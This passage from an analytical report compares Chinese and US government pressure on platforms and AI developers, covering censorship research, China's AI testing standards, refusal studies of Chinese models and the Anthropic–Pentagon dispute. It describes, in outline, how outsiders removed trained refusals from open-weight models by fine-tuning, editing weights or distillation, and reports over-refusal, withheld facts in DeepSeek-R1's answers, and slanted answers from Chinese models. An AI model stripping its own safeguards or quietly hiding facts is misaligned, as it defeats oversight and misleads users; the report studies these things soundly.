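Sina Weibo had about 150 censors at the time. They often made a post invisible to everyone except its author, so the author wouldn't notice and complain. CPJ's *Challenged in China* (2013) reports that a leaked Sina notice set a five-minute deadline for handling "harmful" posts.

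The CAC also runs national campaigns on particular themes. In one against the misuse of AI, cyberspace authorities removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included impersonation of real people and content that harms children, which many governments would want to remove. But the totals come from the government and don't show how many of the items were lawful.

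### Why companies delete more than they are told to

Chinese law bans content in very broad terms, such as "disrupting social order and stability", and officials' complaints can be just as vague. In January 2018, the CAC rebuked Weibo for carrying "content of wrong public opinion orientation" (quoted in ChinaFile's *Weibo Whack-a-Mole*). A manager could tell from this that the company was in trouble, but not which posts to delete next time.

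Under amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026, a company that fails to stop banned content can be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) in serious cases. The staff directly responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*. If a manager thinks a post has a one in a thousand chance of bringing the company a 2 million yuan fine, the expected cost is 2,000 yuan, far more than a single post is likely to earn. A platform can also be closed, which is worse than a fine. Fanfou, China's first microblogging platform, was offline for 16 months in 2009–10 after its users posted about riots in the Xinjiang region.

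The Chinese government may keep its censorship requirements vague on purpose. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) interviewed people involved in censorship, who were often unsure what the government required. The researchers suggest that this uncertainty can itself be a means of control, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. The researchers also set up their own Chinese social media site, closed to the public, so that they could ask software suppliers how to censor it. The suppliers offered a huge variety of methods and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

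WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, seems to have overreacted in this way during the Communist Party's congress of October 2017. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab sent the text of news articles to a group chat from a Canadian account and checked whether a Chinese account received it. When a message disappeared, they cut it into ever smaller pieces until they found the combination of words that had triggered the block. *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* (Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2020) reports 531 blocked combinations, nearly a third of them about President Xi Jinping. But before the congress opened, WeChat also blocked 42 neutral combinations about party policy and ideology, all from articles by Xinhua, the official news agency.

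The Party had no obvious reason to suppress its own slogans, so I think caution at Tencent is the more likely explanation. However, the researchers couldn't establish whether WeChat or the state had chosen the words, and officials may have preferred silence to a discussion they couldn't predict. By September 2018, WeChat had unblocked 75.7 per cent of the combinations, as one would expect if the company was reacting to a temporary risk.

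### Which posts disappear

The best-known study of Chinese censorship, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013), concluded that the state tolerates criticism but censors posts that could lead to collective action. King, Pan and Roberts used software to download posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and later check whether each post was still online. About 13 per cent had been removed.

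The researchers identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts censors deleted during each burst with the share at other times. On average, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about protests or anything else that might bring people together, 1 point lower during bursts about government policies, and 4 points lower during bursts about other news. Censors even deleted many posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour didn't criticise anyone, but it had sent crowds to the shops.

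This method missed posts that a site blocked before publication. In the 2014 study, the same researchers therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly varying the subject and whether the post supported the government. Writing about an event with the potential for collective action raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticising the government made almost no difference.

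The experiment is strong evidence that censors tolerated criticism in 2013, but I doubt they still do. In 2017, WeChat blocked phrases about Xi for longer than any other kind, and nearly all of those still blocked a year later were critical. Ruan and colleagues also cite a later analysis by the political scientist Blake Miller, which found that Weibo censored criticism, political humour and collective action at similar rates. Users can face punishment too. Zheng (2026), in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, reported that police had punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings.

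The government has a reason to leave some criticism online because the posts help leaders find out about corrupt or incompetent local officials. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, who studied Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, conclude that the state weighs this information against the threat that criticism poses to its stability.

Companies also leave up posts that officials want removed. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) analysed leaked Sina documents and found that the company disobeyed 16 per cent of government directives. The main reason was that Sina didn't want to censor more strictly than Tencent, which ran a rival microblog. For example, in January 2013, journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* protested because someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Party. The logs that CPJ obtained show that Sina's managers told their censors to restrict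 posts about the protest, but not to be stricter than Tencent.

A platform can delete more than the state requires and still disobey some directives, because its incentives differ from post to post. One extra deletion does a platform almost no harm, but millions of them make it dull and drive users away. A company will be most cautious during a party congress, when officials are watching closely, and more relaxed when a minor agency demands that it bury a popular story. Sina still obeyed 84 per cent of directives, and it disobeyed the others to protect its traffic, not its users' rights. Tencent closed its rival microblog in 2020, so Weibo may now have less reason to resist.

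### Party committees and golden shares

The state also has people inside the companies. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires businesses to accommodate it. In a private company, the party committee has no general right to overrule the board, so its influence depends on who sits on it. At ByteDance, which created TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, one party secretary was also editor-in-chief, the executive in charge of censorship.

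"Golden shares" give officials more definite powers. These are small stakes, usually 1 per cent, that carry special rights over the company. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a board seat and the right to review content, according to *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (The Irish Times, 2023), a republished Financial Times investigation.

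The newspaper obtained the bylaws of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. In April 2021 three state groups together paid 2 million yuan for 1 per cent of the unit. At that price the whole unit would be worth only 200 million yuan, so this was not an ordinary investment. The state groups could name one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some business questions. But the company couldn't appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief without Wu's approval, and Wu could also chair its "content safety committee" or choose who did.

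ByteDance said the unit had no say in its global operations. The bylaws are good evidence of official control over content in China, but they don't prove that Wu could control TikTok.

There is less evidence about Alibaba. In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's investment fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary, and people involved said the aim was to tighten control over the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Tencent was still negotiating a state shareholding that month, and wanted a government body from its home city, Shenzhen, to hold the shares instead of the Beijing fund. Tencent apparently had some choice of shareholder, but one person briefed on the talks said the state would remain involved.

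### What the data laws require

Chinese companies must help the state investigate their users as well as censor them. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies and to keep network logs for at least six months. The 2026 amendments mostly raised penalties. The maximum fine for neglecting security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million for ordinary operators, and from 1 million to 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendments also extended the law's reach abroad from activity against critical infrastructure to any conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity.

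The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The agency must follow a "strict" approval procedure, but it doesn't need a judge's warrant. The law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission. An American warrant for such data could therefore force a company to break either US or Chinese law.

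Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law is more controversial. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese company must spy on request. In a 2018 submission to the US telecoms regulator, lawyers for the equipment maker Huawei argued that Chinese law doesn't let the authorities force a manufacturer to plant secret access points in its equipment, and that intelligence agencies must obey the law too. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice.

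Huawei's lawyers are right that the text doesn't specify what a company must hand over or build. But I find Clarke more persuasive, because vague wording only helps a company that can ask an independent judge to interpret it narrowly. Yahoo lost its challenge to American surveillance orders in 2008, but it got to argue its case before a judge. No Chinese company is publicly known to have brought such a challenge, and the duty of secrecy in Article 7 would make one hard to detect.

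Companies also use their own judgement in some of their reporting to the state. Gallagher and Miller (2021) found in *Who not what* that social media companies choose which users to report, and that who is posting often matters more than what they post.

### Is it a partnership? Ant and Didi

In return for this work, Chinese platforms get protection from foreign competitors. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, and King and colleagues note that RenRen and Weibo offered close substitutes. A company that earns billions in a protected market may reasonably see the state as a partner. Two cases from 2020 to 2022 show how much this protection helps a company that disagrees with the state.

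Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was due to list its shares on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, a world record. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and criticising financial regulators. The regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. They later made Ant restructure as a financial holding company, with stricter capital requirements. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that Ma also co-founded, was fined 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021 for abusing its market power. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

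The regulators had a real concern. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of the lending on its own books, so banks would have taken most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. That risk could justify stricter rules, but it doesn't explain why officials waited until two days before the shares were due to start trading. Ma's speech probably affected the timing.

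Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested Didi delay the listing while it checked its data security. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days after that, it ordered app stores to remove the app, using some private platforms to punish another. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, and fined its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The app returned to the stores in January 2023.

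Didi may well have mishandled its passengers' data. But the CAC imposed the most damaging penalty first, a year before it announced its full findings. Didi could apparently ignore a suggestion, as Sina could ignore some directives, but it couldn't resist once the CAC decided to make an example of it.

Both cases look much more like subordination than partnership. The companies can bargain, delay and sometimes disobey in everyday matters because the state needs them to run popular services and keep the economy growing. That need limits the government. The Irish Times reported that by early 2023 it was backing away from heavy fines, which had scared off foreign investors, and taking more golden shares instead. But officials chose to relax the pressure without being ordered to by a court.

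A Chinese company can in theory sue a government agency, but the judges answer to the Party. In January 2017, the head of China's highest court told them to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Didi announced that it accepted the CAC's decision and thanked the authorities for their guidance. By contrast, X Corp sued the Indian government and lost, but it could still appeal and keep operating.

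## How does China apply this system to generative AI?

China makes companies test their generative AI models before the public can use them, and holds the companies responsible for what the models write afterwards. It requires the tests because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so its developer can't wait for a bad answer to spread and then delete it, as Weibo's censors can with a post.

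### From testing to launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other regulators issued them in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress. They took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only uses a model internally is exempt. Article 4 requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image.

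Article 17 sets extra requirements for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits any general chatbot. Such a chatbot goes through four stages.

1. Security assessment: the company tests its training data, model and safeguards, or hires someone else to do it. Senior managers, including the company's legal representative, sign the report.
2. Algorithm filing: the company gives the CAC details of the algorithm behind the service.
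3. Registration: the company submits its assessment report and needs clearance before it launches. Apps that only connect to a registered model have a simpler procedure.
4. Continuing duties: a company that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

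By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia. In addition to the companies' own tests, CAC teams audited models and concentrated on their answers to politically sensitive questions, according to research by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cited by Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

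### What the companies have to measure

"Core socialist values" is as vague as the rules that Weibo's managers had to interpret, but a technical standard turns it into pass marks. A national committee published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The main numbers are the same in both versions.

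| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" information |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
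| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Many of these are not political, such as discrimination by age or gender, breach of copyright, and invasion of privacy. The political risks are in a group of eight that includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. "Harming the national image" could easily cover an accurate answer about a massacre or a corrupt official.

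Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of those eight risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. They should update the test questions at least monthly and the keywords at least weekly, so they can add the names from a new scandal within days.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company shouldn't be able to pass by adding a keyword filter to an otherwise unchanged model.

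Developers also can't make a model refuse every question about China. The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and a model that refuses more than 15 out of 300 fails. The developer therefore has to teach it acceptable answers. This limit protects users from useless chatbots, but it also gives developers a reason to train models to give the official view rather than refuse.

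The standard also covers users. Under the 2024 version, companies were to take measures such as suspending anyone who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set its own limit but requires the company to disclose it to users. For models that run on a phone or laptop, it requires a keyword filter on the device and safety logs that the company or user can export.

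It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The 2025 version is formally a recommended standard, and CSET doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it alongside a research institute of the police ministry, and so had a chance to keep the tests achievable.

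### Rules on fraud, children and dependence

China also has newer AI rules that mostly address problems other governments worry about. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated content a visible or audible label showing that AI made it, and a hidden label in the file's data identifying the service that produced it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about AI-generated content. These rules mainly target fraud, impersonation and fake news, but a hidden label could also help police trace a satirical video to the service that made it.

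In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for chatbots that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that companies may not offer virtual companions or romantic partners to minors. Companies must also assess the safety of their services and take steps against addiction, with extra protection for children and the elderly, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that the United States should learn from the Chinese rules and treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults as well as children.

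The companion rules are partly political, since they contain content requirements and the CAC lists national security among their aims. But banning the sale of romantic AI companions to minors doesn't help the Party suppress criticism, so not every Chinese AI rule should be counted as censorship.

China still has no national AI law. On 3 November 2026, the government's planning agency said it would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and officials are planning safety standards for AI from development to deployment. They gave no timetable. Until they publish a draft, nobody can tell whether the law would change how China treats political content.

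### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (three versions of GPT and two of Llama). They collected answers in 2023 and 2025. They drew their 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

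BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, 8 to 22 per cent compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

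A test of newer models shows more clearly what triggers a refusal. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, for 216 in all, changing only the names of the cities and the government. When asked in English, the four main Chinese models tested (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on a petition in Canada but directed a user with the same plan in China to official channels.

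The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people but only 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found on Chinese social media in 2011, when censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four models could usually tell the difference, correctly labelling 95 per cent of such criticism as not mobilising anyone when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them.

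A human censor who leaves some criticism online helps leaders learn about local problems. A chatbot developer gains nothing from that information and could get into trouble over a bad answer, so it has good reason to block too much.

A model can also withhold help without refusing. In Chinese, the same models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests, for instance by giving heavily qualified answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. Some newer models hardly refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, answered all 16 of its questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, but its answers got the highest possible score for slanted language. The sample is tiny and another AI model did the scoring, but the result is what one would expect if developers have to limit refusals without allowing forbidden answers.

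Chinese models also differ in how readily they criticise China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models in English to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial claims and 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests for the uncontroversial claims but 18 per cent for the critical ones, and Kimi K3 with 88 and 24 per cent. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied with 99 and 92 per cent, much like Google's models. GLM might behave differently in Chinese, which the researchers didn't test, but the result shows that a developer subject to Chinese law can release a model that usually agrees to write posts critical of China in English.

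### Is regulation the cause?

A Chinese model might avoid discussing Tiananmen because its developer trained it to, or because it learned from Chinese internet text that was already censored. Pan and Xu tried to distinguish between these explanations in three ways.

The first test compared the models' responses in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, a model should avoid sensitive subjects mostly in Chinese. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

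The gap between the two groups was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. This suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious about everything. The comparison does less to rule out the training-data explanation, because the subjects missing from the Chinese internet are the sensitive ones.

They also noted that ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is weak evidence that the measures increased refusals, because it rests on one model, and ChatGLM came from a university team that may have had different priorities.

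Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor in the refusals but acknowledge that their study can't prove it caused them. Their conclusion seems right, and training data clearly matters too. Osmonbekov (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although neither developer has to follow the CAC's rules. American models in the study by Liu and colleagues also refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere.

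Models from other countries also have gaps. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures, in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in all the groups, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. China stands out because its government sets the requirements and can block models that fail them from the market.

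### Filters and weights

A developer can censor a chatbot in two ways. It can run a filter on its own servers that checks the user's question or the model's answer and can block it, which affects only people who use the developer's service. It can also train the model to refuse or to give a particular answer. Training changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so the trained behaviour is part of every copy of the model.

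Filters tend to be crude. Quelle and colleagues found that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts based on China-critical claims before the model could answer. According to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), DeepSeek's filter rejected ordinary questions about the revenue of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, because the company's annual report quoted a speech by President Xi Jinping. Kimi refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Such refusals were very rare across the study, but a financial analyst would not have known why they happened.

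Filters can also affect more than a single answer. Pan and Xu observed Ernie Bot telling users to change the subject and then erasing the earlier conversation.

Censorship trained into a model is harder to notice than a blocked answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 646 sensitive topics. DeepSeek's service blocked only 12 of them outright. On others, R1 mentioned relevant facts in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1 also censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own computers, without DeepSeek's filter.

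### What happens when foreigners modify a model

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods that outside groups have used on R1. Some trained it further on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid. Others found the parts of the model most associated with censorship and edited or removed them. Both methods reduced political refusals and left most of the model's reasoning ability intact.

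A company can also train a new model on a Chinese model's answers, which is called distillation. CTGT, an American company that makes customised models, did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed they did (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

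This result may not apply to other models. CTGT tested only one pair of models and built the new one for financial work, so its training data may have included few of DeepSeek's political answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. Whether censorship survives probably depends on which answers a company copies and which model it starts from.

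The Chinese government therefore has less influence over foreign users of open-weight models than over people who use a Chinese chatbot. But most companies that build a product on a Chinese model have no reason to test its answers about Tiananmen, so some of the censorship will probably remain. The same methods can also remove restrictions that nearly everyone would want to keep, such as those against helping hackers.

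### AI as a tool for censors

Chinese companies also use AI to censor people. Under the 2025 standard, they are supposed to screen users' questions with keywords and classification models, which sort text by meaning and can catch forbidden ideas expressed without the forbidden words. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the technology company 360 and another firm improved their software to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately, according to an official report that Pan and Xu quote. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives government funding, reported in December 2025 that large Chinese platforms had automated much of their moderation and were selling the tools to smaller companies.

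Replacing most of China's human censors with software would remove much of the risk that a censor ignores an instruction or leaks it, as a Weibo employee did. No good public estimate exists of how far this replacement has gone, and companies still employ people to handle difficult cases and keep up with policy changes.

Some of the evidence on surveillance comes from American developers, which increasingly publish reports on how states misuse their models, as Quelle and colleagues note. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The request is not evidence that anyone built the system. These developers also see only their own users, so a Chinese police force running a domestic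 model on its own computers would never appear in their reports.

### What the rules have not prevented

China's rules have not stopped its developers from making rapid progress. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights within eleven days, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Compliance must take time and money, but hundreds of services have registered, and training a model to avoid sensitive subjects doesn't seem to stop it from becoming good at mathematics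 or programming.

The government has also let companies release their best models for anyone to download, although this weakens its control over the models' output. A Chinese developer can add a name to its own chatbot's keyword list, but not to copies already downloaded abroad.

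## How has the US government pressed AI companies over what their models say and do?

US officials have pressed AI companies through investigations, purchasing rules and, in one case, a formal finding that a company's product endangers national security. They rely on these methods because they cannot keep a chatbot off the market for giving political answers they dislike, as the Cyberspace Administration of China can.

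### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might break Missouri's consumer protection law, because the companies present chatbots as sources of fact. He also suggested that the companies might lose the immunity that federal law gives websites for other people's content. He demanded internal records on how they select or suppress material. Microsoft got a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

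Both legal theories are weak. A ranking from best to worst is an opinion, so no evidence could prove it false. The immunity law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, doesn't require a website to be neutral, and it may not cover text that a company's own model writes.

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for Bailey. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally its own protected expression. A developer could argue the same about how it trains a model to answer. Courts haven't settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words are speech.

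If chatbots' answers are speech, Bailey's letters look like coercion under *NRA v. Vullo*. He could investigate and sue the companies, he mentioned laws he might use against them, and he objected to a political opinion. In August 2024 a federal judge had blocked his investigation of Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, as probable retaliation. At the time of the letters, Missouri was still suing the federal government for pressuring social networks, in the case that ended with the 2026 consent decree.

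### The order against "woke AI"

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when people ask them for facts. The models must also be politically neutral and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Google had apologised for errors of this kind in 2024.

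The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure. A company has to give the agency its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how it built and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the guidance discourages them from demanding a model's weights. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

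The government has a strong case for setting conditions on what it buys. An agency that wants accurate pictures of the Founding Fathers can refuse to pay for inaccurate ones, and the order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the government can't legally use its money to control what a recipient says outside the programme it is funding. The Supreme Court applied that limit in 2013, when it struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal grants.

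That limit is hard to apply to AI, because a developer usually sells roughly the same model to everyone. If an agency wants a model that avoids a certain view of race, the developer can add written instructions to the agency's copy alone, which leaves other customers unaffected. But if the developer retrains the shared model, every customer gets the new answers. Training a second model for one buyer is expensive, though developers sometimes do it, as Anthropic does with its special Claude models for national security agencies.

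In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, so the government's influence does not come mainly from the amount of money involved. The companies presumably wanted the government's goodwill and the large contracts that might follow, which gives them a reason to satisfy the order even where its meaning is unclear. The word "neutral" is vague, but DEI is the order's only example of dogma, so companies can infer which complaints to expect.

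OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025. This is weak evidence that the order changed the models, since both companies had worked on the problem before the order was issued. The order is much milder than China's rules, which apply to every public chatbot, whether or not the government is a customer.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed what the military could do with a model. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

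US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about these prohibitions when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

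That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an AI system could reconstruct the daily movements of millions of people from phone locations that agencies buy from data brokers, without anyone clearly breaking the law.

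In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, which would exclude it from military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

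Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

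Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

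### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's post. It published extracts from the contract the next day, and amended the contract a few days later after criticism from users and staff. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but it also limits the two uses that Anthropic was worried about.

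The published text of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two signed it.

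The amended text on surveillance is stronger. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with data bought from brokers. But the ban begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what was already illegal.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on weapons or other military equipment, keeps control of its safety software, and has engineers with security clearances who can follow how the Pentagon uses the models. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He had a competing interest, because OpenAI had just replaced his company, Anthropic.

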